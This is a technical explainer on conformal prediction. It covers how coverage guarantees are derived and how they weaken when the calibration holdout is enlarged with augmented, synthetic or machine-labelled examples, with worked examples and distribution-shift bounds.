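# Conformal calibration on augmented or synthetic holdout data and the validity of risk guarantees in deployment

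## What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model to produce a set of possible answers for each new input, instead of a single answer. It sizes the sets so that they miss the true answer no more often than a chosen rate, such as 10% of the time. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). The method makes no assumption about how the model works or how accurate it is, which explains much of its appeal for neural networks, whose errors are hard to analyse directly.

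The method needs a holdout, a set of labelled examples that are kept out of training and used only to set a threshold. Many papers call it the calibration set. The holdout examples and the new cases must be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Because labelled examples cost money, people sometimes enlarge a small holdout with altered copies, generated examples or examples labelled by a machine. The chosen error rate may then not hold for the cases that the system handles in deployment.

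### The procedure

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay it out in roughly these steps:

1. Fix the trained model and choose a score, a number for how badly a candidate answer fits an input according to the model. Higher means worse. For an image classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives to a label will do.
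2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n holdout examples.
3. Choose an error rate α and take as threshold the k-th smallest of these scores, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the holdout has 200 images and α is 0.05. Then k is 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, rounded up to 191. If the 191st smallest score is 0.93, the system will output every label that the model gives a probability of at least 7%. A clear photograph may get one label, and a blurred photograph may get six.

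The nominal coverage, 1−α, is the target success rate. The procedure computes the threshold's rank from n+1 rather than n, so with 200 holdout examples and a 95% target it uses the 191st smallest score, which gives an average coverage of 95.02%. Exactly 95% of the holdout lies at or below the 190th score, but using that score as the threshold gives an average coverage of 190/201, or 94.5%. The error rate on the holdout is only a noisy estimate of the true one, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that a threshold chosen to match the target on the holdout does not quite guarantee the target coverage.

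### Where the coverage comes from

A small case with nine holdout examples and α = 0.1 shows how the proof works. Here k = 9, so the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. When a tenth example arrives, the system misses its true answer only if the new score is the largest of the ten. If the ten examples are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest score, so this happens one time in ten.

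Suppose there are n holdout scores and one new score, with no ties. The true answer is in the output exactly when the new score is at or below the k-th smallest holdout score. Under exchangeability, the order of the examples carries no information, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n+1. This is the only step that uses exchangeability. The probability that the new score is at or below the threshold is therefore k/(n+1). Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). If there are ties, the lower bound still holds and the sets can only become more cautious.

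This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise give valid coverage. However, a bad score forces the system to include a large random sample of the possible answers in its output, so a 95% guarantee alone doesn't show whether a system's answers are useful.

The score must not depend on the holdout, because a model trained on those examples will tend to fit them better than it fits a new one, and the new score's rank is then no longer uniform. The error rate α must also be fixed before anyone looks at the holdout results. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, found an earlier paper that counted the failures first and then used the count to define α. They show that a valid guarantee with α defined this way has to hold for all possible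 counts at once, which makes it weaker.

If the holdout comes from a different source than the new cases, the rank of a new case's score among the holdout scores is no longer guaranteed to be uniform, and coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on how the sources differ.

### Losses other than a miss

A plain hit-or-miss criterion does not suit every task. A program that outlines a tumour in a scan will nearly always miss a few pixels, and what matters is how many. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to the expected value of any loss with an upper limit B that never grows as the output becomes more cautious. Let λ be the setting that makes the output more cautious as it rises, and let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the holdout. The rule is to take the smallest λ for which

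(n·R̂(λ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ α.

The numerator is the total holdout loss plus the largest possible loss on the new case. So the rule requires the average loss over all n+1 cases to be at most α even if the new case has that largest loss.

With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, B is 1 and the rule becomes a count. For n = 200 and α = 0.05, the number of failures plus one, divided by 201, must not exceed 0.05, so at most 9 failures are allowed. Ten failures, exactly 5% of the holdout, would be too many. Nine failures leave 191 scores at or below the threshold, which is the same threshold that split conformal prediction gives, since the two procedures coincide for this loss.

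The proof resembles the rank argument. If we knew all n+1 losses, we could choose the least cautious setting at which their average is at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. The actual rule substitutes the largest possible loss for the new case's unknown loss, so it always picks a setting at least as cautious. Since more caution cannot raise the loss, the expected loss is still at most α.

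In one of the paper's experiments, the task was to outline gut polyps, the loss was the share of polyp pixels missed, and α was 0.1. Each of 1,000 random splits used 1,000 images as holdout data and the remaining 781 for evaluation. The loss averaged 0.0987 across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The average agrees with the theory, but with a standard deviation that large, many individual splits had a loss above 0.1.

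Some losses violate the condition that caution never raises the loss. For example, the share of wrong labels among those a system outputs can rise or fall as the set of labels grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that violate the condition, the rule can fail almost completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. Replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at any setting at least as cautious repairs the rule, but the repaired rule is very conservative unless the original loss nearly met this condition.

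### One holdout, one threshold

Both guarantees are marginal, meaning that they average over the draw of the holdout as well as over the new case. A deployed system, however, applies one threshold, computed from one holdout, to thousands of cases. Its long-run success rate depends on that threshold, and can fall below the guaranteed level even though the average over possible holdouts does not.

We can calculate exactly how much this matters when the scores are continuous and the examples are independent draws. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short proof in an appendix. Once the holdout is fixed, so is the threshold, and coverage on future cases is F(threshold), where F(t) is the probability that a new score is at most t. Applying F to the n holdout scores gives n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Coverage is the k-th smallest of these,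 which follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n+1), the figure from the rank argument.

The marginal guarantee fixes only this mean, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses; how often a holdout is badly unlucky depends on the lower tail. For a target of 90% the formula gives:

| Holdout size n | k | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Holdouts with coverage below 90% | Holdouts with coverage below 85% |
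|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 39% | 18% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 45% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 48% | under 0.001% |

A larger holdout makes shortfalls in coverage smaller, but not less likely. Nearly half of all holdouts of 1,000 examples give coverage below the 90% target, a larger share than among holdouts of 20. The main reason is that the distribution of coverage for small holdouts is skewed: a minority of very low values pulls the average down, so more than half of the holdouts lie above it. Rounding up adds a little to this effect. With 20 examples, about one holdout in fourteen gives a threshold that covers less than 80% of future cases, and the user has no way to tell from the procedure that this has happened. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes, because coverage then typically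 lies between 88% and 92%.

Measuring coverage on a finite test set adds noise. Measured coverage follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is wider than the distribution of true coverage, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) sets out. With 1,000 holdout examples and 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 1.3 percentage points, instead of 0.9 without the test-set noise.

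The rank argument needs only exchangeable examples to guarantee the average, but the Beta law requires them to be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn in their textbook that if the examples are merely exchangeable, the holdout's quantiles need not approach the true ones as n grows, and a guarantee for the individual holdout is no longer available. This matters for any scheme that enlarges a holdout with examples that depend on one another.

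### Guarantees for the threshold in use

Someone who calibrates once and then deploys may want a stronger guarantee: with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the holdout, the risk at the chosen threshold λ is at most α. Here δ is the tolerated chance of drawing a holdout that leads to a risk above α. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates et al., 2021) gives such a method. As in conformal risk control, λ sets the size of the prediction sets, and larger sets mean a smaller loss. The method computes an upper confidence limit on the risk and chooses λ so that this limit, rather than just the average loss, is at most α. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expectation, gives the simple limit R̂(λ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n holdout examples.

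Learn then Test provides the same kind of guarantee through hypothesis testing. For each candidate setting, it uses the holdout data to test the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, and it keeps only the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis. More tests mean more chances of a false rejection, so the method corrects for their number, most simply by dividing δ by the number of candidates. Jake Snell and colleagues note in *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) that Learn then Test relies on this correction, whereas risk-controlling prediction sets rely on a loss that moves in one direction as a single setting changes. The correction makes Learn then Test applicable to losses that go up and down, and to several settings at once. Angelopoulos and Bates use it for a classifier with one threshold for flagging unfamiliar images and another for the size of its answer sets.

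The stronger guarantee requires more data. With the same 200 holdout examples, α = 0.05 and 0/1 loss, and with δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin alone is 0.076. This is already more than α, so no threshold would pass even if the holdout contained no failures. The exact binomial calculation is much tighter and allows 5 failures. The marginal rule allows 9, but coverage then falls short of 95% for about 45% of holdouts.

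Angelopoulos and colleagues argue in the risk-control paper that their method is far more efficient than the high-probability methods, since its risk approaches α at a rate of 1/n rather than 1/√n. This is right if the goal is to control the average risk. But the high-probability methods are slower because they also protect against an unlucky holdout, and for a system calibrated once and used for a long time, that protection seems closer to what most people would understand by "the error rate is below 5%". For the 0/1 loss, split conformal prediction can provide the same protection. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe in their textbook how to get it by running the procedure at a stricter nominal level, chosen from the Beta distribution. In the example, this means aiming for 97% to get 95% with the desired confidence.

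### Which cases bear the errors

Averaging over new cases can also hide poor coverage within a group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A system that always covers the true answer in group A and never in group B has 90% coverage overall, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee even though it is useless to everyone in group B.

Coverage of 90% for each individual input would be better, but no method can provide it in a useful form without further assumptions. The textbook proves this for continuous inputs, where no exact value repeats. Any procedure that achieved per-input coverage for every possible distribution would have to return intervals of infinite expected length, even for well-behaved data. Intuitively, the true answer might behave quite differently at one exact input, and a finite sample would almost surely not include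 that input.

If there are only a few known groups, a separate threshold can be set for each one using its own holdout examples. The guarantee then holds within every group, although it can still hide a class of failures that nobody defined as a group. Splitting the holdout also leaves fewer examples for setting each threshold. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for models that predict stress-related failure in aircraft. Engineers want an error estimate for each region of the airframe, but simulations and experiments are expensive, and some regions have very few data points. The paper proposes replacing the guarantee about average coverage with a probabilistic guarantee about the coverage of the specific predictor being used. This agrees with the standard method when the holdout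 is large and remains informative when it is small.

### The smallest usable holdout

The procedure is uninformative when the calibration set is too small. The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so k must not exceed n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. At α = 0.05, the minimum is 19 examples. With 18, k is still 19, so there is no k-th score and the threshold becomes infinite. The system then outputs every possible answer, and the guarantee holds trivially because the true answer is always included.

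The minimum grows quickly as the tolerated error shrinks, to 99 examples at α = 0.01 and 999 at α = 0.001. With exactly 19 examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the largest score in the holdout, so a single odd example can determine it, and coverage falls below 90% for about 13.5% of holdouts. At the same α, the high-probability version with δ = 0.1 needs at least 45 examples by the exact calculation and 461 with Hoeffding's inequality. When groups have their own thresholds, these figures apply to each group separately, so fifty regions of an airframe at α = 0.05 need at least 950 examples.

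Rare events make it worse. Suppose a filter for toxic comments may miss at most 1% of them. The relevant holdout consists of toxic comments only, and someone has to find and label at least 99 before the procedure can return anything but "flag everything". With numbers like these it is not surprising that people look for substitutes, of which there are three main kinds:

- An augmented holdout adds altered copies of its real examples, such as rotated images or paraphrased prompts.
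- A synthetic holdout consists of examples that a generative model or a simulator has produced.
- A machine-labelled holdout has real inputs, but a model or a vote among several models supplies the labels that a person would otherwise have given.

Augmented and synthetic examples increase n directly, while machine labels increase it by making real inputs usable without human labeling. A larger n gives a usable threshold and a narrower Beta distribution. But the formulas hold only if the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the others, and adding substitute data does not by itself ensure this.

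## How much coverage is lost when the holdout differs from deployment

Suppose the holdout scores follow one distribution, Q, and the scores in deployment follow another, P. Write F_Q(s) and F_P(s) for the probability that a score from each distribution is at most s. With a fixed threshold t, the realised coverage is F_P(t). The procedure chose t so that F_Q(t) is close to 1−α, so apart from random error in t,

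shortfall in coverage = F_Q(t) − F_P(t).

Suppose the holdout scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target coverage is 90%. With a large holdout, the threshold is 1.28. If the deployed scores follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 0.5, coverage falls to 78%, and with a mean of 1 it falls to 61%. The table also includes a 99% target, for which the threshold is 2.33, and cases where the deployed scores are lower than the holdout scores.

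| Mean of deployed scores | Coverage at a 90% target | Coverage at a 99% target | Largest gap between F_Q and F_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98.9% | over 99.9% | 38.3 points |
| −0.5 | 96.3% | 99.8% | 19.7 points |
| 0 | 90% | 99% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 96.6% | 19.7 points |
| 1 | 61.1% | 90.8% | 38.3 points |

At the stricter target, the same shift adds fewer percentage points to the error rate but multiplies it by a larger factor. A shift of 1 raises a 10% error rate to 39%, roughly four times as high, and a 1% error rate to 9%, roughly nine times as high.

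### Bounds on the shortfall

Nobody knows F_P before deployment, so theorists bound the shortfall by some distance between the two distributions. The simplest is the Kolmogorov distance, the largest vertical gap between the curves F_Q and F_P. The shortfall at any threshold cannot exceed it. The Kolmogorov distance, in turn, cannot exceed the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event, because "the score is at most s" is one such event. Finally, the score is a function of the data, so every event about scores is also an event about the data. This gives a chain:

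shortfall ≤ Kolmogorov distance ≤ total variation between scores ≤ total variation between data.

For the shifted normal scores, the first two distances happen to be equal. With a shift of 0.5, both give a lower bound of 70.3% on coverage, and the actual coverage is 78.3%.

If the total variation distance between the holdout and deployment distributions is ε, the limit on the error rate rises from α to at most α + ε. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) state this rule for phishing filters, where the error to control is a false alarm on a legitimate email. They describe a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day. With a limit of 1%, about 500 legitimate emails a day go to analysts. A distance of 0.02 between the holdout and the deployed emails would allow about 1,500. When α is very small, the bound is therefore useful only if the two distributions are extremely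 close.

### Why only the scores matter

The last step in the chain can make the bound so loose that it is almost uninformative. If a simulator stamps a small watermark in the corner of every image, a detector can separate synthetic from real images without error. The total variation distance between the data distributions is then 1, and the bound based on it allows any coverage, including zero. But if the watermark doesn't affect the model's scores and the synthetic images are otherwise exactly as hard as real ones, the two score distributions are the same and the threshold is right.

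Calibrating on realistic synthetic data can also make the threshold too low. For example, a generator might produce convincing photographs but leave out the motion blur and poor lighting that cause most of a model's large errors.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) make the same point about their own bounds in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, and give an example where the two distances differ. The inputs form a time series in which each value depends on the one before, the outputs are a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise, and the model is a least-squares fit. The data are clearly not exchangeable, but the model's errors come almost entirely from the noise, so they are very nearly exchangeable when the sample is large relative to the number of input variables.

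Coverage at a single threshold t depends on F_P only at t, so the holdout doesn't need to match the whole deployed score distribution. Suppose again that the holdout scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the deployed scores have mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.5. The two distributions share a 90th percentile, so coverage at a 90% target is correct. At a 50% target, however, the threshold is 0 and coverage is only 10%. A synthetic holdout that passed a check at one error rate may therefore fail at another.

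### More synthetic examples

Synthetic data is appealing because n can be as large as anyone likes. A larger n reduces the random error in t, but t then converges to the 90th percentile of Q, which is the wrong value if the 90th percentile of P is different.

With the shift of 0.5 and 100 synthetic examples, coverage on real cases averages about 79% over possible holdouts, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. With 10,000 examples, it averages 78%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The threshold is high enough by chance to give at least 90% coverage in about 0.4% of holdouts at n = 100, and practically never at n = 10,000. The Beta distribution from the previous section still describes F_Q(t), the coverage on further synthetic cases. A user who calculates it at n = 10,000 will get a very narrow range around 90%, but that range does not describe coverage on real cases.

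What if there are some real examples too? The obvious thing is to pool them with the synthetic ones and run the usual procedure. The pooled examples and a new real case are not exchangeable, though, because the new case is certain to be real and most of the others are not. If a share π of the pool is real, the threshold satisfies π·F_P(t) + (1−π)·F_Q(t) = 1−α in large samples, and rearranging gives

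shortfall = (1−π) × (F_Q(t) − F_P(t)).

So real examples reduce the bias roughly in proportion to their share of the pool, regardless of their number. The next table shows this for 100 real examples, a 90% target and the shift of 0.5, ignoring random error. The last column shows average coverage in the worst case, where every synthetic score is lower than every real score.

| Synthetic examples added to 100 real ones | Coverage on real cases in the example | Coverage with the worst possible synthetic scores |
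|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 80.2% |
| 900 | 80.1% | 1.0% |
| 9,900 | 78.5% | 0% |

The last column follows from counting. With 100 real and 100 synthetic examples, the threshold t is the 181st smallest of 200 scores. At least 81 of those 181 scores must be real, so t is at least the 81st smallest real score, and the rank argument applied to the real examples alone gives coverage of at least 81/101. In general, with m real examples in a pool of n, the error rate is at most α(n+1)/(m+1), whatever the synthetic examples are. Doubling a real holdout with synthetic data can therefore at most roughly double the error rate, but with a tenfold enlargement at α = 0.1 the bound is close to 1 and gives no meaningful protection.

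Calibrating on the 100 real examples alone gives the right coverage on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. When synthetic examples dominate the pool, a shift in the scores of about 0.15 standard deviations lowers coverage by 3 points at a 90% target. Adding synthetic examples therefore seems worthwhile only if the generator is more accurate than that in the upper tail of the scores. Otherwise, it replaces a random error of known size with a systematic error of unknown size.

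### Holdouts whose examples come from different sources

The formulas so far treat the holdout as one distribution, or a mixture of two. Barber and colleagues proved a bound that allows every holdout example to have its own distribution and the examples to depend on one another. Let Z be the sequence of n holdout examples followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the i-th example and the new case swapped. Write S(Z) for the list of scores. For ordinary split conformal prediction, Barber and colleagues show that

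coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n+1)) · Σᵢ TV(S(Z), S(Zⁱ)),

where TV is the total variation distance and the sum runs over the n holdout examples.

The bound extends the rank argument to cases where swapping scores changes their distribution. A swap changes the probability of any event, including the event that the new score is among the largest, by at most the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap. The bound averages these distances over all possible swaps. If no swap changes the distribution, the distances are zero and the original argument holds.

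This condition is much weaker than requiring the whole dataset to be nearly exchangeable. The paper gives the example of coin flips whose probability of heads alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. Over a long sequence the alternation is easy to detect, so the sequence is far from any exchangeable one. But swapping two flips barely changes the sequence's distribution, so coverage falls by at most a small amount.

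For independent examples, each term in the sum is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the i-th example and the new case. The factor of 2 comes from the bound's generality. When all holdout examples come from one distribution, the direct argument above shows that coverage falls by at most d. In the shifted example, d is 0.197, so the general bound guarantees coverage of about 54% with a large synthetic holdout, while the direct bound guarantees 70%. Actual coverage is 78%, well above both guarantees.

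The general form of the theorem also allows each holdout example to have a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The threshold becomes a weighted quantile, and the average in the bound becomes a weighted average with 1 + Σwᵢ in the denominator. Someone who trusts real examples more than synthetic ones can give the real ones larger weights. With 100 real examples at weight 1 and 900 synthetic ones at weight 0.1, the coverage in the example rises from 80% to about 86%, and the guaranteed level rises from 58% to 73%.

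The weights must be fixed in advance, unlike the likelihood-ratio weights of *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), which depend on the data and correct for a known shift. Setting every weight to zero removes the loss of coverage, but the system then outputs every possible answer.

Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, using a version that refits the model for each candidate answer. With a 90% target, the unweighted method covered 85.2% of cases. Weights that shrink by 1% for each step into the past raised coverage to 89.0%. On a randomly shuffled copy of the records, which is exchangeable by construction, the unweighted method covered 89.9%, so the change over time accounts for the loss.

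### The same bound for other losses

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend the result to conformal risk control, for losses that lie between A and B. The expected loss is at most

α + (B−A) · Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · TV(Z, Zⁱ),

where w̃ᵢ is the weight wᵢ divided by 1 + Σwᵢ. The new ingredient is a short lemma: if a quantity always lies between A and B, its averages under two distributions differ by at most B−A times their total variation distance. A hit-or-miss loss has B−A = 1, which gives back the bound on coverage.

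In a test on simulated data, each case had up to ten labels and the loss was the share of true labels missed. The limit on the average loss was 0.2. The ordinary method had an average loss of 0.246 when the relationship between inputs and labels changed abruptly twice, and 0.225 when it drifted gradually. Giving recent examples more weight reduced these losses to 0.196 and 0.182. When the data did not change, the weighted method had a loss of 0.181, compared with 0.191 for the ordinary method, so it was slightly more cautious than necessary.

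An earlier bound in the risk-control paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues adds up the distances instead of averaging them. With 1,000 independent synthetic examples, each at a distance of 0.01 from the real cases, and a loss between 0 and 1, the summed bound on excess risk is 10, which is no restriction because the loss cannot exceed 1. The averaged bound is about 0.02.

### Wasserstein distance

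*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap in coverage using the Wasserstein distance W, the average distance that scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If L is the highest value of the holdout scores' density, the gap is at most √(2LW). The paper uses W instead of total variation because total variation doesn't reflect where two score distributions differ, while the loss of coverage depends on how they differ near the threshold.

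For the shifted normal scores, W is the size of the shift and L is 0.399. The Wasserstein bound is then 63 points for a shift of 0.5 and 89 points for a shift of 1, compared with 20 and 38 points from total variation. The Wasserstein bound is tighter in other cases, such as when the holdout scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the deployed scores are the same except for rounding to two decimals. Total variation is then 1, because the rounded scores fall on 101 values that the unrounded ones almost never take. The Wasserstein bound is about 7 points, and the true gap is at most half a point.

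The objection is fair, but W also adds up differences over all thresholds, so it is no more specific to a given α. It depends on the scale of the scores too, so replacing them with their logarithms changes the bound but not the output sets or the coverage. The better argument for W is that a training procedure can reduce it. Xu and colleagues split W into a part due to changed inputs, which they reduce by reweighting, and a part due to a changed relationship between inputs and answers, which they reduce with a penalty during training. On six datasets, this brought the coverage gap down to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. They assume that deployed cases come from an unknown mixture of the training sources, which may not hold for a new generator or population.

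### Easier and harder holdouts

These distances don't show whether a shift will cause too little coverage or too much. Barber and colleagues prove a matching upper limit on coverage and note that predicting the direction requires further assumptions. Coverage falls if outputs become noisier over time and rises if they become less noisy.

When the holdout is easier for the model than the deployed cases, the holdout scores are lower, so the threshold is too low and coverage falls below the target. A harder holdout has the opposite effect. With a 90% target, coverage can rise by at most 10 points but fall by as much as 90. In the first table, a shift of 1 adds 9 points when the holdout is harder and removes 29 when it is easier. Coverage above the target means that the system returns larger sets, or flags more cases, than it needs to.

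A harder holdout is safe if its scores have first-order stochastic dominance over deployed scores. This means that F_Q(s) ≤ F_P(s) for every s, so a holdout score is at least as likely as a deployed score to exceed any given level. Then F_P(t) ≥ F_Q(t) at whatever threshold t the procedure picks, and the marginal guarantee carries over to deployment. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) applies this to a holdout that mixes clean and contaminated examples, as naive pooling also does. If the contaminating scores dominate the clean ones, coverage on clean cases stays at or above the target, though the prediction sets may be larger.

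Coverage can fall below its target even when synthetic scores are higher on average than real ones. Suppose both are normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 for the synthetic scores and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the real ones. A 90% target then gives 87.3% coverage, and a 99% target gives 95.2%, so the error rate is nearly five times the intended 1%. A generator would have this effect if it made typical cases a little too difficult and left out the rare, extreme ones.

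A user with one error rate also doesn't need dominance over the whole range. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026), on calibration with noisy labels, describes weaker orderings that suffice when α is small enough. Random label errors are a natural case, because a wrong label usually has a higher score than the right one. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) derives conservative coverage when, among cases of each class, the true label tends to score lower than every other label. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that coverage holds under label noise in many realistic settings, but also proves that adversarial noise can make it fail.

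Dominance is hard to establish in practice because it depends on both F_P and F_Q. Adding blur or noise to holdout images makes it more plausible, but confirming it requires scores from real data.

### Why some knowledge of deployment is necessary

A synthetic holdout by itself contains no information about the deployment distribution P, and no choice of threshold can make up for that. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage in every possible deployment of a classifier with 100 labels. One possible deployment consists of a single image whose correct label is "heron". Another consists of the same image with the correct label "stork", and so on for all 100 labels. The holdout and the image are the same in all these deployments, so the method must include each label with a probability of at least 90%. Its prediction sets for that image therefore contain at least 90 labels on average.

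Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that if a method for predicting a sequence of numbers always returns a bounded interval, then for any ε there is a shift under which the next interval misses the true answer with probability at least 1−ε, except in a fraction ε of possible histories. This is because some range is wide enough to contain nearly every interval the method might return, and the shift can put the true answer outside that range. The result holds even if the method has seen every earlier case and the new input, because the shift affects only the answer.

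The standard conformal proof gives every ordering of the data equal weight, which exchangeability justifies. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, a 2024 paper, extends the guarantee to other data by weighting each ordering by its probability. To compute these weights, a user must know the joint distribution of the holdout and deployed cases.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points to online methods that still give a weaker guarantee under arbitrary shifts. They guarantee coverage on average over the stream of cases, but not for any particular case. These methods adjust the threshold after each observation of whether the prediction set contained the true answer, so they need the true answers to become available after the predictions.

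Unlabelled inputs from deployment help only with an added assumption. In the heron and stork example, the image is the same in both deployments, so unlabelled images cannot distinguish them. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) assumes that class proportions change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, and unlabelled inputs can then be enough. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use unlabelled data to estimate the loss of coverage and reduce it. A random sample of labelled cases from deployment needs no such assumption, because the share of their scores at or below t estimates F_P(t) directly.

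## Holdouts enlarged with altered copies of real examples

Image classifiers usually train on rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of their training images, and a small holdout can be enlarged the same way. With 50 versions of each of 200 images, the holdout has 10,000 rows. The formulas for n = 10,000 overstate the precision of the threshold, because the versions of one image depend on each other and carry less information than 50 separate images. Altered images may also be easier or harder for the model than the images it receives in deployment.

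Dependence between rows and a shift in distribution can each occur without the other. Exact copies of an image have the right distribution but depend on each other completely. If one altered version replaces each image, the rows are independent but may follow the wrong distribution.

### Ten examples copied 100 times

With ten real examples and a 95% target, the correct rank is k = ⌈11 × 0.95⌉ = 11. There are only ten scores, so the system outputs every possible answer.

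Now suppose someone enters each example 100 times and runs the usual procedure on the 1,000 rows. The procedure then picks the 951st smallest score as the threshold. The largest of the ten real scores fills the top 100 rows, so it becomes the threshold. A new score exceeds all ten real scores with probability 1/11, so the expected coverage is 10/11, or 90.9%.

The table shows the same calculation for larger holdouts, always with 100 copies and a 95% target.

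| Real examples | Rows | Average coverage | Actual standard deviation | Standard deviation calculated from the rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 30 | 3,000 | 93.5% | 4.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 95.0% | 2.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 95.0% | 0.7 points | 0.07 points |

With exact copies, average coverage falls short of the target by less than (1−α)/(n+1), where n is the number of real examples, so the shortfall soon becomes negligible as n grows. But anyone who counts each copy as a separate example will underestimate the standard deviation of coverage by a factor of about ten, the square root of the number of copies, however large the holdout is.

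The damage is greater for methods that guarantee a low risk with high probability. With 1,000 rows and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is 0.034, so at α = 0.05 the method accepts the largest real score as a threshold. The guarantee is then at least 95% coverage for 90% of holdouts. But all ten real scores fall in the lower 95% of the distribution with probability 60%, so 60% of holdouts give less than 95% coverage.

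Altered copies reduce the effective sample size less than exact copies do. Let ρ be the correlation between two versions of the same example in whether their scores fall below a given threshold. With m versions of each of n examples, the share of rows below the threshold varies as much as it would with nm/(1 + (m−1)ρ) independent examples. For ten examples, 100 versions and ρ = 0.5, this is about 20. Adding more versions would hardly help, because the effective number of examples cannot exceed n/ρ, which is 20 here.

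### When the alterations change the difficulty

Stutz, Roy and colleagues measured how much the image alterations typically used in training change a classifier's performance in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023). They took 5,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and made 25 random alterations of each. The classifier's accuracy was 71.3% on the original images and 60.2% on the altered ones. When the threshold was set on original images to reach 90% coverage, actual coverage was about 90% on original images but only slightly above 80% on altered ones.

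Adding altered images to the holdout raised coverage on altered test images considerably, and ten versions per image raised it more than two did. The answer sets became larger for both altered and unaltered images. Both changes are expected when altered images are harder, and the higher coverage may justify the larger sets if deployed images will be degraded in similar ways. Alterations that make images easier, such as cropping out a cluttered background, would have the opposite effect.

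### Averaging p-values over the copies

Stutz and colleagues also propose a method that gives a guarantee despite the dependence. It uses another way of writing the conformal rule. For a candidate answer with score s, define the p-value

p = (1 + number of holdout scores that are at least s) / (n+1).

The system outputs an answer if its p-value p is greater than α, which gives the same sets as the threshold. By the rank argument, the p-value of the true answer is at most α with probability at most α.

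With altered copies, the method works as follows:

1. Make m versions of every holdout example, where version 1 is the original and the others are random alterations.
2. Make m versions of the new input in the same way.
3. For each candidate answer and each version number j, compute a p-value that compares version j of the new input with version j of the holdout examples only.
4. Average the m p-values and output the answer if the average exceeds α.

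Each p-value in step 3 is valid by itself, because it compares n+1 examples that went through the same treatment. Step 2 is essential because if the system doesn't alter the new input, it compares an original image with altered ones, and the ranks are no longer uniform.

Using the average p-value guarantees coverage of at least 1−2α. The p-values depend on each other in an unknown way because they all come from the same examples, and the factor of 2 allows for the worst case. Let q be the probability that the average p-value for the true answer is at most α. Over any event with probability q, a uniform p-value has a mean of at least q/2, which is the mean of its lowest values, from 0 to q. The average p-value therefore has a mean of at least q/2 over the event that it is at most α. That mean is also at most α, so q ≤ 2α.

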